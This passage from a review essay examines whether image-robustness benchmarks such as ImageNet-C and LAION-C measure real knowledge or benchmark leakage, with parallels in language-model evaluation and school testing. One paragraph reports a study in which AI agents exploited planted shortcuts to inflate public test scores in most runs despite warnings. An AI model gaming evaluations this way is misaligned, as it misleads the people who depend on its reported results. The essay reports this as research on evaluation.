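| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Most of the distorted pictures therefore still contain enough information to identify the class. The exception is Stickers at the highest intensity, where even the retrained network reached only 14% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. Li and colleagues suspect the retrained network relies on features people would not use, and they do not recommend such training for making models robust.

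Training on LAION-C's exact distortions added 35 points on Mosaic and 43 on Stickers, so a future model whose training data included LAION-C pictures could look far more robust than it is. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on the benchmark except for analysis, but nobody enforces that request on people who scrape pictures from the web.

### Does difficulty indicate novelty?

Li and colleagues reason that if models solve one benchmark almost perfectly and fail on another, the second is probably less like their training data. Failure on LAION-C is weak evidence of this, because they made the benchmark hard on purpose, adjusting each distortion until, at the highest intensity, either people or a mid-sized network could only guess. One could make ImageNet-C just as hard by adding more blur, even though blur would be no less familiar to the models.

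Models can also continue to struggle with familiar distortions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine recent models that answer questions about pictures. Mild frosted-glass blur, a type of corruption included in ImageNet-C since 2019, lowered their accuracy on one set of questions by about 8 points, while a severe reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from distortions such as stretching the picture locally or enlarging it, even though programs routinely resize pictures.

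A better sign of a distortion's novelty may be how much a network improves after training on it. If the network had already been trained on many mosaics, another 336,000 distorted pictures should have helped it less. By this standard, Vertical Lines, with a gain of 42 points, was much newer to the network than Luminance Checkerboard, with a gain of 10. But a small gain can also mean that the network already had the right invariance. Repeating the training with ImageNet-C's corruptions would at least provide a comparison for these gains.

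Distortions unusual enough to be missing from the training data may also be too unusual to matter in practice. A roadside camera, for example, will never record a bus made of bent vertical lines. Li and colleagues accept that their distortions are highly artificial and use them as a stand-in for the unexpected inputs a deployed model might receive. They support this choice with the benchmark's design rather than with a measured link to failures in deployment.

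Some evidence connects ordinary synthetic corruptions with failures under a real camera, even for models that have probably seen those corruptions before. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used photographs that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed again under varied camera and lighting conditions. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the original pictures by the probability the classifier gave to the correct class, averaged over nine kinds of synthetic corruption at two severities. The 20% of pictures with the lowest averages included 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% of those under mild print conditions. Ranking by confidence on the clean picture instead found 58% and 36%. A developer can use the corruption ranking to identify pictures that are likely to fail, but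 not to tell which model is more robust.

ImageNet-C scores also still partly predict performance on unfamiliar distortions. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means that the two benchmarks order about 83% of model pairs the same way. So much agreement would be unlikely if ImageNet-C scores reflected only training on blur and noise.

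### Models against people

Exposure cannot easily explain how well the best models did on LAION-C. In a laboratory, Li and colleagues showed 19 people distorted pictures, each for 2.5 seconds, and gave them another 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. They collected 11,400 answers.

| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
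| Vertical Lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The model with the highest overall score averaged 67.5% across the six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best human results. Models have become much better at handling unfamiliar pictures since the noise experiments of 2018, and Li and colleagues call the result reassuring.

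On LAION-C, the models are furthest ahead of people where something covers the object, and they may be identifying it from the background. Li and colleagues note that at high intensities little of the object remains in a Stickers picture, but a model that sees scraps of sea can still guess "boat". Guessing from the background would not help a driver who needs to know whether a half-hidden shape is a cyclist. Models and people also made different mistakes, so success on LAION-C does not mean that a model will cope wherever a person would.

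The top model's training may also overlap with the test. It learned by *masked image modelling*, in which a network fills in hidden parts of a picture. Li and colleagues suggest that this may have prepared such models for partly covered objects. BEiT-v2, another model trained this way, has the second-highest Stickers score in their results (43.8%) despite a middling score overall. But it scores only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, so practice with hidden parts does not help with every kind of cover.

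### Practising the task in language models

Language model developers have the same problem in a form that is easier to measure. Training on the test *task* requires only practice on questions of the same kind, not copies of the test questions as in contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give several examples. Some developers include question-and-answer exercises in the text that a model first learns from, and others choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more recent method, which trains on the documents most similar to benchmark questions.

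Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect on 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used two tests, MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which sets mathematical word problems. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, because around that time developers began to report practices that amount to training on the task. Then they fitted

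A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where A is a model's accuracy, C the amount of computation used to train it, and r the accuracy of random guessing. Below the threshold c, more computation does not help, and above it accuracy rises in proportion to log C, at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random error. The number of interest is θ, the average lead of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

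They then trained every model on the same data for each test before testing it again. The data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal, some of them from chance-level accuracy, while newer ones improved only a little. Afterwards, θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both tests.

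Two further experiments suggest that the newer models lead because of practice with the task, not memorised answers. In the first, the researchers trained only some of the older models on the task, which gave those models a lead over the rest much like that of the newer models. In the second, they changed the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag usually score a model by which answer it rates as the most probable continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant lead on them. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, a lead of similar size appeared. When they removed the list of options from MMLU, the lead there disappeared. Memorising MMLU's answers would not explain why a model does better on ARC after a change of format.

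The GSM8K result is more open to dispute. Training on multiple-choice questions mostly teaches a format, but training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach mathematics. The newer models' 19-point lead could then have been a real difference in skill, which the older models closed through that training. Either way, the lead was real for anyone using the models without further training.

Later work supports the adjustment for comparing models but also shows its limits. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and the average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76. They say the adjusted score measures a model's potential, and recommend testing without the adjustment to find out whether a model is ready for use. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical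 paper from 2026, proves that ordinary benchmarks leave developers in a contest with no stable outcome, whereas the adjustment gives, under mild conditions, a single stable outcome that ranks models by their underlying quality.

The choice of practice material also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on which set of 1,000 examples it practised on. To avoid this variation, they let each model practise on the test questions without the answers and rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. In ordinary testing, models with extra training in mathematical reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the model they were built from. After this practice the gap almost vanished, although one family,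 DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept an advantage.

### Would equal practice work for robustness?

Robustness researchers could copy the procedure by training every network on the same set of ImageNet-C images before testing. A network that had seen little blur on the web would then catch up with one that had seen a lot, and the ranking would show which network learns to handle blur best. That would help an engineer choose a network to adapt for foggy roads.

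But the procedure would defeat the purpose of ImageNet-C, which was meant to test how networks respond to corruptions they have not met. MMLU tests knowledge, and practice with multiple-choice questions can remove differences in exam technique while leaving most of the differences in knowledge. The network that Li and colleagues retrained scores 93.6% on Vertical Lines, but it could still fail on a seventh distortion, just as Geirhos and colleagues' networks failed on the noise left out of their training. Wang and Heckel's version would be even less suitable, since the networks would practise on the test pictures themselves.

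A compromise is to train every network on the same set of corruptions and test it on a dissimilar set, such as ImageNet-C-bar or LAION-C. This would equalise the augmentations that developers choose and keep some novelty in the test, but it would not equalise the networks' earlier exposure to web images. To do that, researchers would have to filter the training data, as the 2024 CLIP experiment did, and train every network on it from scratch.

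## How can encoded knowledge be told apart from benchmark leakage?

Few readers of a robustness paper could filter a web-sized training set and retrain every network. They must judge how much the network has learned about the world, and how much about the test, from a description of the training, a benchmark score and perhaps a few other results. It helps to ask where the knowledge came from, how broad the claim is and whether the gain transfers beyond the benchmark.

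### Source, scope and transfer

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the knowledge came from the expected conditions of use or from the test. An engineer may train a model on foggy images because it will be used on foggy roads, or because fog is one of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) make a similar distinction between datasets. They consider training on extra rotations "off-limits" for Rotated MNIST, because researchers create that dataset by rotating digits through chosen angles and everyone knows in advance what will change. For datasets whose differences arose naturally, they consider it sensible to use prior knowledge, and they train on mirrored, cropped and recoloured images.

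If two teams add the same fog to their training images, they get the same network, even if one team did it because fog occurs in the real world and the other because the benchmark includes it. Outsiders can rarely check which reason a team had. The two reasons also often lead to the same choice of corruptions, because Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions for their benchmark that are common in camera images.

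One test is whether a robustness claim stays within the shifts that the developers trained for. A team that trains on fog and claims robustness to fog passes, but it needs more evidence to claim robustness to corruption in general. A reader can check this by comparing the claim with the training recipe, without knowing anyone's motives. However, a claim that passes can still be false, for instance if real fog differs from the simulated fog used in training. The recipe may also omit shifts that appeared in the network's training images from the web. Finally, "fog" has no exact definition, so someone has to decide whether thicker or patchier fog still counts.

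The transfer question is whether the gain carries over to a dissimilar test. Only this question, of the three, checks a broad claim directly, but either answer can mislead. Training on fog may encode sound knowledge about fog even if it doesn't help with checkerboard patterns. A gain on the new test may also come from a new overlap between the training augmentation and the test, as probably happened when Random Erasing did well on CIFAR-10-C-bar.

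The weight of each question depends on the claim. Someone buying a camera for a foggy road needs a claim of the right scope and a test in real fog, and has little reason to care where the developers got the idea. For a claim that a method improves robustness in general, transfer matters most. The source of the idea matters most when nobody has run a test unlike the benchmark, because a method designed around the benchmark is more likely to have an inflated score.

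### How knowledge of a test reaches a model

Training on the test's own corruptions is the most obvious form of leakage and the easiest to disclose. Similarity between augmentations and corruptions is harder to notice, since it can arise from combinations of harmless operations. Information can also leak when a team tries many settings, such as learning rates or augmentation strengths, and keeps those that score best on the test images, even if it never trains on those images.

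Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the effect of this in *domain generalisation*, where researchers train a model on several collections of pictures, called domains, and test it on another. They might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, for example, and test on sketches of the same objects. Many papers in the field did not state how the settings were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven datasets and nine algorithms. They drew 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain, and picked the best combination in three ways. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

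The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for finding features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. In Colored MNIST, the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain.

| How the researchers chose the settings | Ordinary, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
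|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Pictures from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Choosing settings on the test domain added about two points for ordinary training and three for IRM, enough to reverse their order. Most of IRM's gain came from Colored MNIST, where it rose by more than 18 points. The two methods tie on that dataset when both are tuned on the training domains, but a paper that tuned only IRM on the test domain would have reported an 18-point lead for IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat the procedure for choosing settings as part of an algorithm and ask researchers to label any result that involved the test domain.

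Knowledge of a test can leak into a field's methods even if every team behaves well. Suppose 20 teams submit equally good methods, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best score will be almost two points too high. Other teams then build on the winning method and inherit some fit to that particular test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and calls benchmarks for domain generalisation contradictory, because anyone who evaluates a model on a new domain has already used that domain. It also says that researchers still need benchmarks to monitor progress.

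### Evidence that repeated use does little harm

By 2019, researchers had tuned models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test pictures for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) investigated whether this had inflated the scores. They repeated the original procedures for collecting and labelling pictures to obtain 2,000 new test pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested a wide range of published models on them.

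Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error E into three parts:

E(old test) − E(new test) = [E(old test) − E(old source)] + [E(old source) − E(new source)] + [E(new source) − E(new test)].

A "source" here is the population of pictures from which a test set comes. The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, the amount by which tuning on the old pictures inflates the model's score. The middle bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two populations. The last is chance, which for 10,000 pictures is only about one point either way.

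The drop in a single model's accuracy can't be divided among its sources, so the researchers compared many models. The better models lost less. If tuning had inflated the scores, recent models should have lost the most, since they built on years of other people's tuning. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so models with 90% and 95% on the old test would get about 79% and 88% on the new one. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11. The models' ranking hardly changed on either dataset.

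Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they instead selected the candidate pictures that human annotators had most often matched to the right label, ImageNet accuracy was two points above its original level. They could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that would not affect the choice between models.

### Why fifteen corruptions are different

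These results concern new pictures, but a robustness benchmark also needs to represent new corruptions. Mintun and colleagues describe corruption robustness as a second learning task on top of the ordinary one, with the augmentations as its training set and the corruptions as its test set. ImageNet's test set contains tens of thousands of photographs, while the second task's has 15 corruptions, some of them near-duplicates, such as the three kinds of noise.

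An average over so few corruptions is uncertain, as their own figures show. AugMix's results on the ten corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar range from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 25.4, with an average gain of 5.3. If those ten were a random sample of all possible corruptions, the average would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, and a 95% interval would run from just below zero to about 11. Testing on more photographs would not narrow the interval, because the variation is between corruptions. The calculation is rough because the ten are not a random sample, but it suggests that an overall gain of a point or two on such a benchmark is weak evidence of a gain on a new corruption.

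Robustness researchers also have more ways to fit their test. Recht and colleagues offer one possible explanation for their result, which is that the usual workflow produces a narrow range of models because everyone trains by similar methods on a fixed training set. A team that designs an augmentation changes the training set and can make its pictures look like those in the test. This gives the team far more room to fit the test than choosing a learning rate does.

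### Checking one exam against another

Education researchers have long had to decide whether rising exam results mean that pupils know more. They check by giving the same pupils an exam nobody prepared them for. One early study, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), examined a large, poor urban school district in the United States that published its schools' results and pressured the schools to do well. The district used one commercial test, called Test C in the study, until 1986, and then replaced it with a similar one, Test B.

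These are the mathematics results for the median school, in *grade equivalents*. A third-grader who scores 4.3 has done as well as a typical pupil three months into fourth grade. The national median was 3.7 at the time of year when the district tested.

| Year | Test | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C, in its last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
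| 1990 | C, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

In the official results, the schools' scores fell when the test changed and then recovered. But when Koretz and colleagues gave the old test to 840 pupils in 1990, the median school scored about four months lower than in 1986. After they adjusted for the old test's easier national norms, the gap between the two tests in 1990 was about six months, so the recovery was largely specific to the new test, Test B.

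To check whether pupils had simply made less effort on a test that did not count, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of Test B, which had new questions of the same kind and did not count either. Scores stayed within one month of the official ones, so neither low motivation nor memorised answers can explain the gap. The researchers inferred that teachers had concentrated on content specific to Test B. The evidence was less consistent in reading, where the median pupil did as well on Test C as on Test B.

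The parallel form corresponds to Recht and colleagues' new photographs, and Test C to a benchmark like ImageNet-C-bar. In this district, Test C revealed a problem that the parallel form did not. Testing on new photographs with the same 15 corruptions could also fail to show whether researchers have fitted their methods to those corruptions.

Later studies found similar gaps between exams on a larger scale. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state exam with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with no consequences for schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state exam, depending on the ethnic group, and by 0.13 to 0.15 on the NAEP. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) finds that state exams across the United States have overstated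 progress relative to the NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years since 2009. It cautions that teaching to the test is only one possible cause, because the exams also cover different material. Similarly, a gap between two tests of robustness to corruptions may mean only that they measure different abilities.

### Splitting the corruptions

Mintun and colleagues argue that robustness researchers should split transformations into training, validation and test sets, as they already do with images, and that the validation transformations should be dissimilar to the test ones. They say that Hendrycks and Dietterich's four validation corruptions would not work well for this because they are too similar to the 15 test corruptions.

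A stricter version of the test holds out whole families of corruptions. Yin and colleagues held out one corruption at a time, so for most of them the training set still contained similar corruptions. Holding out all the noises together would avoid this for noise. The benchmark's four official families are not quite the right groups to hold out, though, because Laugros and colleagues found that noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression all overlap. A careful split would put these corruptions in one group and test on that group after training only on the others.

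Leaving out whole domains can hurt performance when data are scarce. In DomainBed, ordinary training scored about three points lower on average when settings were chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time than when they were chosen using held-out pictures from all the training domains. Most of the gap came from Colored MNIST. Leaving out one domain at a time also assumes that the training and test domains come from a common population of domains, which nobody can check for corruptions that are still unknown.

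*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends that teams who use test results for tuning use several test domains at once. One set of choices can rarely suit all the domains, so tuning improves accuracy less. The paper measures possible leakage as the difference in accuracy between tuning on the test domains and tuning on ordinary held-out data, and finds that this difference shrinks as the number of test domains grows.

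### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

Security researchers face an opponent who can choose the shift. An *adversarial attack* searches for the change to a picture that most increases a particular network's error, and the usual defence is to train the network on such attacks. Until 2019, researchers mostly tested a defence against the same type of attack they had used in training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proposed ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six other attacks, and advised against training on them. One attack adjusts simulated fog until the network fails, and the others use snow, warping, compression, patterned noise and a different limit on the total change to the pixels.

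For each attack, the score divides the network's accuracy by that of networks trained against the attack itself:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six strengths) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies reached by training on that attack).

A score of 100 means the network does as well as it would if its developers had foreseen the attack. The table shows networks trained against an attack that can change every pixel by up to a fixed limit.

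| Limit used in training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Score on the trained attack | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Mild training generalises to some extent, since it helps against attacks that the network has never met. Raising the limit from 4 to 16, however, increases the score on the trained attack by 17 points and lowers the average on the unforeseen attacks by almost five. A developer who looked only at the trained attack would therefore choose the limit of 16 and get a network that is worse on average against the other attacks in the benchmark. Part of the decline may reflect lower accuracy on clean pictures, but a user who expects new attacks would still have a network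 that performs worse against them.

Whether the attacks are "unforeseen" depends on the developer. Fog, snow, warping and compression all have counterparts in ImageNet-C, so a team that had trained on ImageNet-C's corruptions could not count those four as unforeseen. Kang and colleagues' benchmark is also public, so developers can prepare for it as they can for any other.

### Hidden tests, new tests and disclosure

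Keeping a test secret prevents such preparation. Recht and colleagues note that the ideal check on years of tuning would have been a second test set from the original collection, withheld from the start, but they knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Organisers can also limit how much each submission reveals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each algorithm 20 evaluations on the test domain and suggest adding a little random noise to each reported accuracy, which makes small gains from tuning harder to detect and exploit.

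Hidden tests are becoming more necessary as AI agents take over the work of improving scores. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, prediction tasks with tables of numbers, a public test set and a planted shortcut. In one task, the public test and the training data had records from the same sources, so an agent could look up part of the answer. In another, the public test contained near-copies of training records. In a third, the labels were coin flips, so a score that stayed above 50% had to come from fitting the public answers. The shortcuts did not work on a hidden test. AI judges found that 57.1% of the runs had exploited a shortcut, and warning agents against it lowered the rate by only about six points. On the two tasks that scored numerical error, the median gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 for the runs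 that took the shortcut and 0.012 for the rest.

Prasad and colleagues' hidden test works because it lacks the shortcut. If organisers hid only the photographs and used ImageNet-C's usual corruptions, those corruptions would still overlap with the training augmentations. Organisers therefore also need to hide the types of corruption, and to replace them once they are published.

Disclosure takes less work than a new test and lets readers draw their own conclusions. Efe and Temizel (2026) give a good example in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*. Their system inspects photographs of products for faults such as a missing or extra part. They tested it on a random mixture of unchanged, darkened and zoomed-out pictures. They measured the chance that a faulty product gets a higher fault score than a good one, which is 50% for guessing.

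| System | Unchanged pictures | Mixture with darkened and zoomed-out pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD, an earlier method | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD, an earlier method | 96.4% | 62.3% |
| New system, full training | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| New system, without brightness or zoom-out augmentation | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The full version was trained on changes in brightness and zoom, so its 94.1% could be a result of practice on the kinds of change used in the test. Efe and Temizel report this figure but base their claim of robustness on the last row. The practice can have added at most the 1.6-point difference between the two results, which is small compared with the lead over earlier methods. Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position. They excluded augmentations by name, so some other augmentation may still resemble the test, but readers can see exactly which operations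 were removed.

### Five cases

Training on mirrored photographs is a clear case of encoded knowledge. It relies on a fact about the world, that a bus is still a bus whichever way it faces, and mirroring is not one of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Developers usually claim only that it improves accuracy on ordinary photographs, which an ordinary test set can check. Mirroring encodes a false assumption in tasks where left and right matter, such as reading text or telling apart road signs with arrows.

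Fog training for a vehicle passes too, if the vehicle will meet fog and the developers claim nothing broader. They can test the system in real fog and, as a harder check, on the adversarial fog of Kang and colleagues. A poor result on ImageNet-C-bar would not count against such a system. If the developers report an ImageNet-C score, though, they should leave fog out of the average or mark it clearly.

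AugMix's designers aimed at ImageNet-C but removed the operations they recognised from the test, so the design was only partly independent of the benchmark. A claim of general robustness covers more than the operations used in training, so it depends on whether the gains transfer to other corruptions. AugMix kept only part of its gain when tested on ImageNet-C-bar, so it seems to teach networks something general, but less than its original score suggests.

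Patch Gaussian does worse on all three questions when its developers or users present it as a general method. Its designers trained and tuned it on one of the test's corruptions, and little of its gain carried over to ImageNet-C-bar. It is a sound method for noisy pictures, and a developer who expects low light has good reason to use it.

BIRD is a recent case in which researchers held out some corruptions and still left the transfer question open. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, wanted to pass robustness from one network, the teacher, to another, the student, that works on a different dataset. They trained teachers on pictures with all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The student then trained only on clean pictures from its own dataset, with the loss

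α × ordinary loss + (1 − α) × (1 − similarity).

The similarity term compares how the two networks represent a batch of pictures. It is high if pictures that are close together in the teacher's representation are also close together in the student's. The weight α sets how much this term counts relative to the student's ordinary task.

Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested the students on the four validation corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. With teachers trained on CIFAR-10 and students on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, average accuracy over clean and corrupted pictures rose by about 4.5 points, from 52.6% to 57.1%. The best rival method gained about half as much. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 2.4 points, so the whole gain came from the corrupted ones.

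The teacher's knowledge came directly from the benchmark's list of corruptions, and Mintun and colleagues consider the four test corruptions too similar to that list. BIRD swaps the usual roles of the two sets, but they remain just as similar. Rusak and colleagues had found that training on speckle noise helps greatly with ImageNet-C's three noises, and training on those three probably helps with speckle noise too.

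A smaller leak comes from the choice of which layers to compare. Pogoncheff and Beyeler chose them partly by how informative each layer's features remained on pictures with ImageNet-C corruptions. They count all 19 corruption types as part of ImageNet-C, and they do not say they left out the four used in the test. The effect is probably slight, since neighbouring layers worked almost as well.

The finding that a student can learn robustness from a teacher without training on corrupted images still holds. The rival methods faced the same test, so BIRD's lead over them stands for corruptions of this kind. But the paper describes the result as out-of-distribution robustness, and that broader claim needs a test on dissimilar corruptions. C-bar could provide one, since Siedel and colleagues have already evaluated networks on C-bar versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the datasets on which BIRD's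 students trained. Pogoncheff and Beyeler also trained 144 more teachers on random subsets of the corruptions to study what makes a good teacher. A similar experiment that left out both the noises and the blurs entirely would show how much robustness students gain against a family of corruptions that their teachers were not trained on.

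## Do uncertainty estimates trained on known shifts hold under unknown ones?

The tests described so far mostly measure whether a network still gives the right label. Developers fit confidence estimates to particular pictures too, and the estimates may be wrong for others. This is a risk even though keeping confidence in line with accuracy seems easier than getting the label right, since the network only has to be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

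### Good calibration on familiar data is a poor guide

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared common ways of estimating uncertainty. For images, they trained networks on clean photographs with only the usual flips and crops, then measured calibration on 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. They did not fit any method on corrupted images, so overlap between training and test data is unlikely to explain the results.

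The simplest method takes the network's highest output probability as its confidence. Temperature scaling corrects that confidence with one number, which the team fitted on clean held-out pictures. Dropout runs each picture through the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and averages the predictions. A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks, here ten, trained from different random starting points.

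The table gives the median and upper quartile of the calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted test sets, in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

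Temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble on the mildest CIFAR-10 corruptions, with a lower quartile of 2.2 against 3.1, but much worse on the harsher ones. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on familiar data does not usually mean better calibration under shift.

Ensembles probably help because their members tend to agree on familiar pictures and disagree on strange ones. Suppose each of five networks gives its top label a probability of 95%. If all five predict "bus", the average for "bus" is 95%. If three predict "bus" and two predict "bicycle", the average for "bus" is (3 × 95% + 2 × 5%) ÷ 5 = 59%. This doesn't require guessing the shift in advance, but it fails when all five make the same mistake. The advantage doesn't seem to come from the ensemble's larger size, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated. Five members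 gave most of the benefit.

Ensembles were not best on every dataset. On data about clicks on online ads, where the team simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the recorded categories, dropout had the lowest median calibration error, at 8.5 points, compared with 10.0 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling raised the uncorrected model's error from 9.7 to 11.3. A harder test mixed DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria in the training data with sequences from 60 classes outside it. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

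### AugMix's calibration

Unlike these methods, AugMix was designed with corruptions in mind, although its training excluded the 15 test corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues measured its calibration on the same four networks they had used for accuracy. They report calibration as root-mean-square error, so their figures are not comparable with those above.

| Training | Calibration error, clean CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10-C | Share of CIFAR-10-C labels wrong |
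|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7% | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| CutMix | 4.2% | 19.6% | 30.3% |
| AutoAugment, overlapping operations removed | 4.6% | 17.4% | 26.0% |
| Adversarial training | 11.0% | 11.9% | 27.2% |
| Mixup | 13.9% | 11.4% | 23.5% |
| AugMix | 3.6% | 8.5% | 12.5% |

AugMix reduced the average calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 23.0% to 8.5% and was also the best calibrated on clean images. Mixup was the worst calibrated on clean images but the second best on corrupted ones, which again shows that calibration on clean images is a poor predictor of calibration under corruption.

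Much of AugMix's improvement in calibration may come from its higher accuracy. AugMix raised accuracy by 16.5 points and reduced calibration error by 14.5 points. If an overconfident network gained that much accuracy with no change in its average confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink by 16.5 points. Adversarial training halved the calibration error while barely changing accuracy, so it must have lowered the network's confidence. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain AugMix's effect, however. On ImageNet-C, calibration error with ensembles and AugMix stayed almost steady as the corruptions grew more severe and classification error rose, so confidence must have fallen along with accuracy.

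Hendrycks and colleagues tested calibration under shift only on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. AugMix's confidence was about right for the 15 corruptions in those benchmarks, some of which resemble its augmentations. If the calibration gain comes mainly from accuracy, it should shrink wherever the accuracy gain does. Mintun and colleagues found that AugMix gained about five points less accuracy on CIFAR-10-C-bar than on CIFAR-10-C. A network that was equally confident on both benchmarks would therefore be about five points more overconfident on CIFAR-10-C-bar. Measuring AugMix's calibration on that benchmark would test this directly, without new training.

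*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real shifts, using AugMix as a baseline for its own method. Its real shifts were tissue slides from a different hospital (Camelyon17), wildlife photographs from different camera traps (iWildCam) and satellite images of different regions (FMoW).

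| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, AugMix | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.1% | 82.5% | 23.5% | 11.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 86.8% | 71.0% | 12.2% | 17.0% |
| iWildCam | 77.5% | 49.1% | 15.0% | 22.2% |
| FMoW | 52.3% | 27.5% | 41.9% | 48.7% |

Calibration improved where AugMix raised accuracy and got worse where it lowered accuracy. But the losses of 16 to 28 points are so large that AugMix may have been badly set up for this comparison. Zhang and colleagues also found that AugMix lowered accuracy by about ten points on the corrupted version of TinyImageNet, where Siedel and colleagues had found a gain of 11.5. After temperature scaling, AugMix had a lower calibration error than ordinary training on iWildCam and FMoW, though not on Camelyon17. AugMix's good calibration on CIFAR-10-C therefore doesn't always carry over to other datasets,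 but the table is weak evidence that AugMix harms calibration under real shifts.

### Fitting the correction to shifted pictures

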